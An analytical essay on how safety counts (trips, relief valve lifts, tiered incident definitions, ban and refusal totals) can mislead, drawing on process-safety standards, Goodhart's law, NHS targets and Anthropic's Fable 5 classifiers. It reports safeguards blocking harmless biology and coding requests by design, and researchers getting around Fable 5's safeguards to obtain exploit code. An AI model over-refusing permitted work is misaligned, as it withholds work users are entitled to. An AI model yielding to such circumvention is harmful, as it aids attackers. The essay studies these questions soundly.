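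The higher setting is slightly more dangerous because it leaves less time to act. Suppose the pressure is climbing by 0.15 bar a second and the shut-off valve needs 12 seconds to stop the rise, so the pressure gains another 1.8 bar after the trip. With the trip at 10 bar, the pressure peaks at 11.8 bar and the relief valve stays shut, but with the trip at 10.5 bar it would reach 12.3 bar, so the relief valve lifts. A plant that raises the setting can therefore record fewer trips but more relief valve lifts.

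Raising a set point lowers the number of true demands as well as the number recorded. If 10.2 bar lies between the old and new settings, a trip is required at that pressure under the old setting but not under the new one. In an AI service, however, a harmful request is a demand wherever the threshold is, so a developer who moves the threshold changes only the share detected and the number of false alarms.

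Engineers need an accurate demand count partly to check their own designs. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, list demand rates among the assumptions behind a system's reliability calculations and want plants to verify during operation that such assumptions still hold. The safety consultancy exida warns in *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* that if demands come more often than the designers assumed, dangerous events can occur at almost ten times the tolerable rate even though the safety function meets its nominal requirements.

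exida recommends that designers never assume fewer than about one demand in ten years, because nobody can confirm a lower rate from operating records. Even that rate is hard to confirm. If demands arrive independently, a plant needs about 30 years without one to be 95% sure that the true rate is below one in ten years. Moving the set point makes the check harder still, since trips recorded at 10 bar can't be compared directly with trips at 10.5.

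A manager whose plant trips more often than its designers assumed could bring the count down to the assumed rate by raising the set point. This motive is inferred, and Texas City doesn't test it because the tower had no high-level trip to adjust.

Industry rules make such a change visible inside the company. Hauge and Lundteigen explain that under the international standards for safety instrumented systems, engineers who modify a system's hardware or software must return to the relevant design phase and may have to redo the hazard analysis. Hauge and Lundteigen also want plants to track every *bypass*, a temporary disabling of a safety function, for example during a test. A bypassed trip affects the count in the same way as Anthropic's flag.

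### Delays and voting

Engineers can also reduce the number of trips by adding a time delay, without changing the set point. The system then trips only if the measurement stays out of range for, say, three seconds, so a brief spike from electrical noise or a passing surge doesn't cause a trip. If five of the 12 excursions in the example last less than three seconds, the count falls to seven.

When pressure rises steadily, a delay acts like a higher set point, and the difference grows with the speed of the rise. In a slow, everyday excursion at 0.01 bar a second, a three-second delay adds only 0.03 bar. In the rarer, faster upset described above, it adds 0.45 bar, which raises the peak from 11.8 to 12.25 bar and lifts the relief valve.

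Voting means fitting several sensors and deciding how many must agree before the trip acts. Suppose each sensor misses 1 real excursion in 100 and gives a false high reading once every five years, which lasts a day until someone repairs it. If the sensors fail independently, the common arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Real excursions missed | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | One in 5 years |
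| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | One in 2.5 years |
| Two sensors, both have to agree | 2% | One in about 4,600 years |
| Three sensors, any two have to agree | 0.03% | One in about 1,500 years |

Real sensors do worse than this because a single cause, such as ice blocking a shared pipe, can disable them all. But the table shows why plant operators like the three-sensor arrangement, which misses fewer excursions than a single sensor and nearly eliminates false trips.

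A site with 200 trips that each act when either of two sensors signals would have about 80 spurious trips a year. Changing them all to act only when two of three sensors agree would cut that to about one every eight years. If the site's log doesn't separate spurious trips from real ones, its yearly total drops by about 80 while the danger in the process stays the same.

Voting also shifts the effective set point a little. If one of two sensors reads 0.1 bar high, a system that trips on either sensor trips at a true pressure of 9.9 bar, while a system that needs both trips at 10 bar. In the example, the first system would trip about 15 times a year and the second about 12.

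These adjustments often have good reasons behind them. A spurious trip interrupts production, and the restart can be more dangerous than steady running; the Texas City explosion happened during a start-up. Operators who see repeated false trips may also stop believing them or ask for a bypass. A plant that adds a third sensor has probably become safer, and its trip count falls as a result. But a reader can't tell from the count alone whether a plant did that or simply raised its set point.

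### Why a relief valve's setting is harder to change

A trip's set point is usually a number in a control system. An engineer with the right access can change it in minutes, although the paperwork should take much longer. The set pressure of an ordinary relief valve depends on how tightly a spring holds the valve shut. Raising the set pressure means adjusting the spring, testing the valve at the new pressure and resealing it, which leaves a physical record.

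The vessel also limits how far the setting can be raised. Design codes generally require at least one relief valve to open at or below the vessel's maximum rated pressure. If the valve already opens at that pressure, the only legitimate ways to raise the setting are to show that the vessel can withstand a higher pressure or to replace the vessel.

A plant that wants fewer lifts usually has to keep the pressure further below the point at which the valve opens. It can run the process at a lower pressure, or it can lower the trip set point, which produces more trips and fewer lifts. Lift counts are therefore harder than trip counts to improve by adjusting a setting, but a lift is easier to leave unrecorded, as the Texas City records showed.

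Nothing physical limits a classifier's threshold, so a developer can change it for every user at once, and outsiders may notice only by chance. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, a journalist asked it "What is protein?", which triggered the biology safeguard. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the same question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared that week.

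### Refusal rates that Anthropic has published

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic's researchers built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests, a model with the classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to trick it into giving help it should refuse), compared with 14% without them. On real traffic to Claude.ai, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype that the team had tuned to resist attacks refused far more.

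At the base rate of 1 in 100,000 used earlier, a classifier that caught 95% of harmful requests and blocked 0.38% of harmless ones would block about 38,100 of 10 million requests. About one in 400 of the blocked requests would be harmful. Real attackers may succeed more often than the test prompts did, since they keep trying new methods.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, lowered the refusal rate to 0.05% of queries, measured in December 2025 by running the new system alongside the live service on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. This rate includes any harmful requests the system caught, so it is not the false positive rate. But it is a weighted average of the true and false positive rates, so the false positive rate can't be higher than 0.05% unless the system flags harmful requests less often than harmless ones.

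In their experiments, the team set each classifier's threshold so it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with AI models. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, because each one inconveniences the same share of users. It also means the researchers chose the number of refusals on that collection in advance. If the conversations had contained twice as many harmful requests, the same procedure would have produced a higher threshold and the same 0.1% refusal rate.

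Real traffic doesn't match the test collection. The team tuned three systems in this way to the same target rate, but the systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production queries. On the same traffic, the highest rate would produce about twice as many refusals as the lowest.

The comparison also shows that a lower count can come with better protection. The older design refused 0.073% and had 18.7 serious vulnerabilities per million attempts by hired attackers, while the final system refused 0.05% and had 5.05 per million. The final figure rests on a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. Still, the final system's safeguards were probably not weaker, despite its fewer refusals.

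Cunningham and colleagues got this improvement partly from methods that resemble delays and voting. The system averages its score over a run of neighbouring words or word fragments, so one odd fragment can't set it off. It also checks the model's internal activity in every exchange, which takes little compute, and passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combines both scores.

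At those rates, a service with 10 million queries would escalate 550,000 exchanges and refuse 5,000. A company could truthfully describe either number as the suspicious exchanges its safeguards flagged, although the first is 110 times the second.

### Tightening and loosening Fable 5

In 2026 Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the safeguards on Fable 5 and publicly explained the changes. When a classifier flags a request, the service normally passes it to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing it, which Anthropic calls a fallback. For counting purposes, a fallback is equivalent to a block.

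At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but on average in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is a share of sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the research paper. If sessions averaged 20 queries and 5% of sessions had one fallback each, fallbacks would affect 0.25% of queries.

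Some of the false positives were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to react to some requests that it knows are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to slip past, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An engineer who sets a trip well below the pressure that could damage a vessel makes the same tradeoff and gets more unnecessary trips.

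Anthropic tightened the safeguards further after Amazon researchers got around them by prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. When it returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gave no figure for the increase.

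Anthropic presented these extra blocks as a drawback. It had done the same earlier in June, when it made its hidden safeguard against AI development visible and told Fortune (2026) that it was working to reduce false positives "as fast as possible". This is some evidence that it did not want a larger count, but a company facing angry customers would be unlikely to boast about blocking them anyway.

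Anthropic began loosening the classifier in August. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could use it while work on the classifier continued. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

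If the service had recorded 100,000 biology fallbacks per month before the update, it would now record about 15,000. Someone who saw only those totals might conclude that interest in biological weapons had fallen sharply. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the update. In June it published a catch rate for one technique but no false positive rate. An outsider would need the miss rate and the false positive rate from before and after the update to tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just less strict.

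In September, Anthropic announced the next version in *Made with Fable 5.1* and said users of its coding tool could expect another large fall in cybersecurity interventions, of about 60% per session. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic describes the same change as 60% fewer *false positives*, but the two descriptions are equivalent only if nearly every intervention had been a mistake.

Part of the fall came from a rule change. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked searches for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic treated as ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do them. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed these searches but still restricted writing code to exploit the vulnerabilities found. If a programmer asked Fable 5 in August to look for vulnerabilities in her own code, the request could have added one to the count of blocks. The same request in September would add nothing, even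 if the classifier was no better at telling her apart from an attacker.

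## How changing definitions break the record

*Definitional drift* occurs when the rule for counting an event changes but the indicator keeps its name, so totals from before and after the change are counts of different things. For example, a programmer's search for vulnerabilities in her own code could count as a block in August but not in September because Anthropic had changed a rule, without anyone having to make a judgement about her request. When a manager reclassifies a single lift or trip, a reviewer can reopen the file and disagree. When the rule changes, staff classify every later event correctly under the new rule, so an audit of the files finds nothing wrong.

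### Three editions of one standard

API's Recommended Practice 754 is useful for studying how definitions drift because API publishes each change as a dated edition. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018) traces the definitions to a guide that CCPS published in December 2007. API based its first edition on them in April 2010 and published a second in April 2016 and a third in August 2021. CCPS revised its guide after each edition so that a company would put an event in the same tier using either document.

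Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017) describes the 2016 changes. Kelly Keim, an ExxonMobil engineer who was vice-chair of the drafting committee, wrote it. CCPS describes the 2021 changes in the preface to its current guide. The table lists the main changes and which way each should move the totals.

| Edition | Change | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fire damage needed for Tier 1 rises from $25,000 to $100,000 | Down | Up |
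| 2016 | Indoor limit for Tier 1 falls from 50% to 10% of the outdoor limit | Up | Down |
| 2016 | Nitrogen and similar gases join the list | Up | Up |
| 2016 | Liquids with a flash point above 93 °C, released below that temperature, leave the list | Same | Down |
| 2021 | Outdoor releases of strong acids and bases leave Tier 1 | Down | Up or down |
| 2021 | Releases of moderate acids and bases leave Tier 2 | Same | Down |
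| 2021 | New wording for indoor releases, unsafe locations and repair costs | Possibly down | Possibly down |

According to Keim, the committee raised the fire limit to make a Tier 1 fire about as serious as the other events in that tier. The Tier 2 limit stayed at $2,500, so the two tiers together still cover the same fires. The committee lowered the indoor limit because computer models of spreading gas showed that a tenth of the outdoor quantity could do similar harm inside a building, even a well-ventilated one. As a result, a 60 kg leak of flammable gas in a closed compressor house, which was a Tier 2 event under the 2010 edition, has been a Tier 1 event since 2016. The committee added nitrogen to the list because a large release can displace the oxygen people need to breathe.

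The main change in 2021 was that API and CCPS moved corrosives down one tier because their releases had tended to do less harm than releases of toxic or flammable materials. Strong acids went into the Tier 2 category with the highest limits, so some large spills moved from Tier 1 to Tier 2, and some smaller ones no longer counted as Tier 2. CCPS says the change may reduce the number of reported events but "does not lessen the amounts of corrosives that have been released".

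CCPS expects the new wording could also reduce the totals, but it gives no estimate. API now excludes places with controlled access, so a company that used to count a lift because gas had reached a locked platform would stop counting it. Under the four-walls rule, a site that had treated a three-sided shelter as indoors can now use a Tier 1 limit of 500 kg for flammable gas instead of 50 kg. A site that had treated a building with open doors as outdoors has to switch from 500 kg to 50 kg.

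Other bodies adopt these changes at different times. IOGP, the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers, applied the change on corrosives to events recorded from 2023. In 2022, a company whose refinery already used API's third edition could have counted an acid spill there as Tier 2 and an identical spill at its oil field as Tier 1.

### What API's figures can show

API publishes yearly totals for US refineries. It warns in its data sheet for 2020 to 2024 that a year-to-year change is, in general, "not a statistically significant indicator of real change", because there are few refineries and the events are rare. It recommends a five-year rolling average instead. The Tier 1 counts for those years were 85, 96, 92, 85 and 90. The warning is justified because the largest year-to-year change was 11, and two yearly counts of about 90 typically differ by about 13 through chance alone if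 events occur independently.

It accounts only for chance, though. API describes the data as based on the third edition, but companies report each year's events the following spring, so they submitted their 2020 figures before that edition came out. API doesn't mention the change of definitions or say whether it recalculated the older figures.

The omission matters more in the next sheet, where API extends the series to 2011 through 2025. API reports that the rolling averages have fallen by 33% for Tier 1 and 34% for Tier 2 since 2012, and have levelled off in recent years. Its 2024 slides say that a statistically valid indicator requires a consistent definition and a relatively consistent group of reporting companies. This series has neither, because the definitions changed twice and the number of refineries rose from 75 to 92.

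The starting point also makes the decline look larger. The 2012 "average" covers only 2011 and 2012, and 2011 had the highest rates in the series. Measured from 2015, the first year with a full five-year average, the falls are 26% and 28%. These are still substantial, but a change of definition could account for part of them, because all the data in the 2015 average predate the second edition.

It is difficult to tell how large a part the changed definitions played. The sharpest drop in the series came in 2016, the year of the second edition, when Tier 1 events fell from 147 to 84. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 15. The new fire limit probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because any fire it removed from Tier 1 would have gone into Tier 2, and Tier 2 also fell, from 290 to 260. For the limit to explain the whole drop, other Tier 2 events would have had to fall by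 more than 90 in the same year. Tier 1 also rose again to 101 in 2017. It is more likely that 2015 was an unusually bad year.

The 2021 edition had no detectable effect on the totals. Between 2021 and 2022, Tier 1 events fell from 96 to 92 and Tier 2 events rose from 219 to 233. This is consistent with acid spills moving from Tier 1 to Tier 2, but chance could easily produce the same changes. Even with five years of data on each side, chance would shift the difference between the two Tier 1 averages by about six events a year, so nobody could tell from the totals if the new rule removed five a year.

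API's rolling average, meant to smooth out chance variation, also makes such a break harder to spot. Suppose an industry has 100 events every year and a new rule excludes ten of them from the count. The yearly count drops once, from 100 to 90, and stays there. The five-year average falls to 98, 96, 94, 92 and then 90, which looks like five years of steady improvement.

### Definitions that a company writes for itself

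Demand counts are more prone to drift than these totals because they belong to Tier 3, where each company writes its own definition and can change it without telling outsiders. Tier 3 can also include events that no longer qualify for the upper tiers. API's examples of Tier 3 indicators include smaller releases as well as demands, so a moderate acid spill that dropped out of Tier 2 in 2021 may have raised some company's Tier 3 total.

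Suppose a plant counts every automatic trip for two years, then decides to follow CCPS and leave out trips that only protect a machine.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips that prevent a release | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| Trips that only protect a machine | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Total under the old definition | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 |
| Total under the new definition | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
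| Total the plant publishes | 30 | 32 | 16 | 14 |

The same events give a 20% rise under the old definition and a 30% fall under the new one. The published series falls by 53%, which is wrong under either definition. The new definition is the better guide to danger here, and the plant did become safer, but by much less than the published fall.

A manager who wanted the trend to look good could compare the totals under the old and new definitions before choosing one. The plant's written reason for the change would be the same whether or not he had made this comparison.

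### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. More misuse, more users, bulk bans of automated accounts or broader rules for bans could each have contributed to the increase.

A wider written rule is the easiest change to check. When Anthropic reported 1.45 million banned accounts, up from 690,000, it also gave a longer list of grounds for a ban, which added its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy. The longer list might help explain that rise, but not the eightfold growth in the next period, when the list stayed the same. Anthropic could have enforced an existing rule more strictly, for instance against people in unsupported countries, without changing the list. It also says it may warn, suspend or terminate users but does not define "banned accounts", so a reader can't tell whether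 a temporary suspension counts.

Nobody outside Anthropic can test whether user growth explains the rise without knowing the number of accounts, but the appeals provide a rough test of the bulk-ban explanation. If Anthropic had mostly removed automated accounts, few of the owners would have appealed, and appeals per 100 bans should have dropped. They fell only from 3.6 to 3.5. Even if ordinary users had appealed at 5.1 per 100 bans, the highest rate in any earlier period, the 398,000 appeals would imply about 7.8 million bans of ordinary users. That would leave about 3.6 million automated accounts that never appealed, a little over a third of the increase. Scammers may also appeal in bulk, which would weaken this estimate.

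More misuse alone doesn't explain the appeals very well either. If Anthropic had applied the same rules with the same accuracy to a larger number of abusers, it should have reversed about the same share of appealed bans as before, but that share rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Stricter enforcement against real people would explain both the steady appeal rate and the additional reversals, but so would fast user growth combined with more lenient reviewers. It is safe to conclude that Anthropic closed about eight times as many accounts as in the previous half-year, but not that Claude's users became more dangerous.

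### What counts as one demand

A total also depends on the unit counted. Suppose one person uses two accounts to send a chatbot 12 harmful messages across three conversations, and the service blocks every message. The company could accurately report one person, two accounts, three conversations or 12 messages.

Counting people shows how many want help with a weapon. Counting messages is probably better for estimating how often the safeguard will fail, because each new wording is another chance to get through. Multiplying demands by the probability of failure works poorly here because it assumes that each demand has the same chance of succeeding, whereas a person who rephrases a refused request is learning what the classifier reacts to. A relief valve that opens and shuts 12 times during one upset raises a similar problem, because the plant has had 12 lifts but only one rise in pressure to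 explain.

Counting banned accounts can make better detection look like a growing threat. Suppose a scammer opens a new account whenever the company bans the old one. If the company takes 30 days to detect each account, it bans about six in half a year. If it takes three days, it bans about 60. The total rises tenfold even though there is still only one scammer, who now has much less time to defraud anyone from each account.

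AI agents complicate the unit of counting further, because one instruction from a user can lead to hundreds of actions. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps to finish a programming task and the service screens the input and output of each step, for a total of 600 checks. If each check wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless material and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block during the task is about 26%. For a chat of five questions, with ten checks, it is 0.5%. In practice the errors would cluster, because an agent working on security software may trigger the classifier repeatedly while one working on a web page never does. Either way, a developer whose customers move from chatting to using agents will record more blocks per customer, even if their behavior is no worse than before.

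Reports of child abuse material show how much a total can change when the unit of counting changes. By NCMEC's figures, its reporting line received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. Between those years, it began letting companies bundle related reports, so that thousands of people sharing the same viral video could produce a single report. NCMEC's adjusted figure for 2024 was 29.2 million separate incidents. If each 2023 report covered about one incident, reported incidents fell by 19%, and bundling accounts for more than half of the drop in reports.

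The remaining fall of seven million may not mean less abuse. In December 2023 Meta began encrypting private messages on Messenger by default, which prevents it from scanning their content, so a smaller share of incidents may have reached NCMEC. Without the adjusted figure, an outsider could have attributed the whole fall to safer platforms or to encryption. Anthropic's 15,079 reports to NCMEC are similarly ambiguous because the company doesn't say how many files or users they covered.

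### Why definitions should sometimes change

Keeping a poor definition to preserve an unbroken series also has drawbacks. Under the 2010 edition of RP 754, a fire that did $25,000 of damage was in the same tier as a fire that killed someone. If 80 of a company's 100 recorded events are trivial, halving the 20 serious ones lowers the total by only 10%, and managers may overlook the improvement. The trivial events also use up investigators' time.

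A rule's effect can change even when its wording doesn't. API set its fire damage limits in dollars, so as repairs become more expensive, the same damage can put a fire in a higher tier. If repair costs rise by 4% a year, a fire that did $70,000 of damage in 2016 would do about $104,000 in 2026 and move from Tier 2 to Tier 1. API would have to raise the limit from time to time to keep classifying similar fires the same way.

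Severity weighting is another way to deal with minor events. It keeps them in the record but gives them less weight. In CCPS's scheme, a fire that does $100,000 of damage scores one point, the death of an employee nine, and several deaths 27. The API committee voted against making such scores compulsory in 2016, but API made them compulsory in 2021. The scores don't help with events that a new edition removes from Tier 1, because only Tier 1 events get a score.

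The people who revise these definitions often work for companies whose totals will change, which gives them an incentive to loosen the rules. The 2016 edition is evidence that they don't always act on it, since the committee cut the indoor limit to a fifth of its old value and added a class of gases. The 2021 changes mostly lower the totals. CCPS said so in its preface, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding the effect, but it gave no figures to support its claim that corrosives do less harm.

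API's *Standards Plan* appears to list a fourth edition of RP 754, so the refinery series may soon have another break. Readers will at least be able to look up the new edition's date and compare it with the old one, and companies could ease the transition by reporting under both for a while. Anthropic's longer list of grounds for a ban may only describe more fully what the company was already doing, but Anthropic published it without noting whether the count had changed.

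## What happens to the count when it becomes a target

People are more tempted to leave a lift out of the log, raise a set point or narrow a definition when someone's pay or reputation depends on the total. An economist and a psychologist each described the general problem in the 1970s, though neither was writing about safety systems.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) examines the troubles that followed a 1971 change in how the UK authorities managed money and credit. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original 1975 wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a note on the law's history, McIntyre (2000) repeats the usual explanation that banks can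 easily invent new types of financial asset. If the authorities limit one kind of deposit because its growth has tracked spending, banks can offer customers a substitute, and the limited kind stops tracking spending.

The psychologist Donald Campbell studied how governments evaluate social programmes. According to *Campbell's law*, the more people use a "quantitative social indicator" to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor. One of his examples was the body count in the Vietnam War. Earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been too large to believe and impossible to verify, so the US military began to count only the bodies left on the battlefield. It then used the count to judge battalions, which gave soldiers a reason to kill people in order to raise it.

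Under Goodhart's law, a count of relief valve lifts will stop tracking pressure upsets once it becomes a target. Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured may itself get worse, so staff may also run the plant less safely. For example, an operator may wait out an upset because a manual shutdown would add to the count of safety system demands.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a shorter version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She adapted the idea from Keith Hoskin in a 1997 article about audits of British universities. She observed that the more a university expects its students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less that grade distinguishes one student from another.

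### Four ways the link breaks

A count is useful as long as it rises and falls with what people care about, such as the danger in a plant. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimizing a measure can break that link.

Suppose a company has 50 similar plants and gives a bonus to the one with the fewest lifts. If every plant truly averages 20 lifts a year, the lowest count will typically be about 11 by chance alone. The winner is no safer than the others, and next year it will probably record about 20 again, which will look like a decline in safety. This is the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting the best score on an imperfect measure also selects for good luck. No measure avoids this effect completely, but it is smaller when the measure is less noisy.

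Real plants differ in how safe they are, so the one with the fewest lifts will usually be somewhat safer than average, and the bonus will not be entirely wasted. Whether rewarding the lowest count is useless or harmful depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that harm becomes more likely when the gap between the measure and the goal is occasionally enormous. If one of the 50 plants has stopped recording lifts, it wins with a count of zero, even though the company doesn't know how often lifts occur there.

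A measure can also work well in its ordinary range and fail outside it, which is the *extremal* form. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Among plants that record between 10 and 40 trips a year, those with fewer trips may have better control of their processes. But a plant that records none may have hardly any automatic trips installed, as with the Texas City tower, which had no high-level shutdown. If head office extended the trend to zero, it would rank that plant safest.

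Sometimes a company breaks the link between the count and the risk by acting on what it has learned. Suppose most of a site's lifts, and most of its accident risk, come from start-ups. The managers halve the number of start-ups, and both lifts and risk fall. The site is safer, but many of the remaining lifts now come from worn valves that open too early, so next year's total will reflect valve maintenance more than the risk of an explosion. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *causal* and say it can happen even to people who understand the system perfectly. The category also includes managers changing the number directly, for example by raising a set point.

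The *adversarial* form involves people with goals of their own. If a contractor with six plants knows that a customer will choose the bidder with the fewest lifts, it can submit records from only the two plants whose relief valves have no sensors. The customer then unknowingly selects for missing sensors. A reward makes matters worse because it gives people a reason to find other ways to change the number. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that when the British in colonial India offered money for dead cobras, people bred cobras to kill for the reward.

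An AI company could reproduce the cobra story if it judged a team by the number of accounts banned. The team could leave sign-up easy for scammers and ban them each week as they returned. Nobody has shown that a developer does this. But it could happen without intent if the team gave low priority to a sign-up check that would reduce its number of bans.

### Paying for one task among several

A target can also mislead when every entry in the log is accurate. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a model to explain, among other things, why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and staff who respond strongly to bonuses. Employees usually have several tasks, and employers can measure some much better than others. A bonus for the measurable task draws effort away from the rest.

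Suppose a maintenance crew has 100 hours a month to divide between instruments and pipes. Every ten hours spent on the instruments prevent one spurious or real trip. Inspecting the pipes for corrosion prevents leaks, but nobody can count the leaks that did not happen. On a fixed wage, the crew splits its time equally, as its manager asks. If the company then offers $500 for every trip prevented, only the instrument work earns the bonus. The crew moves all its time to the instruments, which prevents five more trips a month but leaves the pipes to corrode.

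An auditor would find nothing wrong with the trip log, because trips really did fall. But the site may be more dangerous, because a corroded pipe can leak without any demand on a trip. The Texas City bonus, which rewarded low injury rates while releases rose by half, fits this pattern, although cost-cutting could also have caused the rise.

Adding more measures has limited benefit. If the company also pays for each inspection, the crew can do inspections quickly and badly. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) summarises the model as showing that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will prevent serious distortion of the results. The employer's best option may then be a weak incentive or a fixed wage.

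The model also applies to AI safeguards. An analyst might ban a thousand spam accounts in an afternoon, or spend a week working out whether one patient user is trying to make a pathogen. If a company publishes only the number of banned accounts, it gets a thousand times as much credit for the afternoon as for the week.

### English health targets

No good study shows what happens to lift counts once managers are judged by them. The closest evidence comes from the English health service. From 2001 the government gave each hospital, ambulance service and other health organisation an annual star rating based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of poorly rated organisations faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood could compare England with the rest of the UK, which did not adopt the system.

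The reported gains were large. The share of accident and emergency patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were using the departments. By March 2003 almost no patients in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. Once the target counted heavily towards the star rating, the worst service reached nearly 70%.

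Some of the improvement was only in the records. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. The number of calls normally declines unevenly as response time increases, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had moved calls from just over the limit to just under it. The refinery equivalent would be leaks recorded at just under 500 kg. The share of emergencies classified as life-threatening also varied, from fewer than 10% at some services to more than 50% at others.

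Hospitals met waiting-time targets in ways that did little for patients. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Patients also had to reach a bed within 12 hours of emergency admission, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

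The worst documented harm came from neglecting a task that had no target. A major hospital met its limit for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The maintenance crew's neglect of pipework is the same kind of failure.

In the studies that Bevan and Hood collected, between 7% and 33% of organisations had manipulated their figures. The 7% figure comes from spot checks at 41 hospital organisations, which found deliberate misreporting at three. The same checks found reporting errors at 19, so manipulation may have been more common than anyone could prove. Nobody audited the data systematically, and much of the evidence came to light by accident.

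A patient survey gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement was real. In official figures, the share of patients who left emergency departments within four hours rose by 19 percentage points, from 77% in 2002 to 96% in 2004/05. In the survey, it rose by eight points, from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The periods don't match exactly, and patients may misremember how long they waited. But a consistent memory error would affect both surveys alike, so perhaps a little under half of the official gain was real.

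A target can discourage large improvements in a figure when each year's result sets the next target. Soviet planners based each factory's target on its output the year before, so managers avoided exceeding it by much. Bevan and Hood quote the advice that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent, "but never 125 per cent". A refinery that bases each year's limit on lifts on the previous year's total gives its managers a similar incentive. After an unusually quiet year, a manager might log brief lifts he would otherwise have ignored, to avoid a strict limit the next year.

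Bevan and Hood also expect manipulation to spread. If a manager logs all 40 lifts and a colleague with identical equipment logs 10, the honest manager looks four times worse. He must either accept looking worse every year or start underreporting too.

### Rising danger and a falling count

The formula for reported events combines the shares for detection, recording and classing into a single share reported. If true demands in a plant rise from 100 to 150 while the share reported falls from 90% to 50%, the count drops from 90 to 75. The published figure then shows a 17% improvement even though true demands have risen by half.

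For an AI service, the error can be in the opposite direction. The table includes a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests in each of two years and lowers its classifier's threshold after the first year. The total includes blocked harmless requests, which are counted as false alarms.

| | True demands | Share reported | False alarms counted | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, year 1 | 100 | 90% | 0 | 90 |
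| Plant, year 2 | 150 | 50% | 0 | 75 |
| AI service, year 1 | 100,000 | 30% | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| AI service, year 2 | 100,000 | 60% | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The service's total grows two and a half times while misuse stays flat. Its protection has improved, because it now answers 40,000 harmful requests instead of 70,000.

A count is a poor guide to danger when the people judged by it can change the share reported, or the threshold, by as much as the danger changes. At the plant, if the share reported could be anywhere between 50% and 90%, a count of 90 means between 100 and 180 true demands, and a count of 75 means between 83 and 150. These ranges overlap so much that the fall from 90 to 75 is almost no evidence that true demands fell. If outside checks showed that the share always stayed between 80% and 90%, the ranges would be 100 to 113 and 83 to 94. These would not overlap, so apart from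 chance, true demands must have fallen.

Large changes are more informative for the same reason. If a plant has always reported at least half of its demands, better reporting can at most double the count. So if the count triples, true demands must have risen by at least 50%.

Anthropic's ban totals do not allow such a conclusion, because nobody outside the company knows what share of abusive accounts it used to catch. If the number of accounts that deserved a ban was the same in both half-years and all the bans were correct, better detection could explain the whole eightfold rise, provided that Anthropic was catching no more than 13% of those accounts in late 2025. That share is low, but an outsider cannot rule it out.

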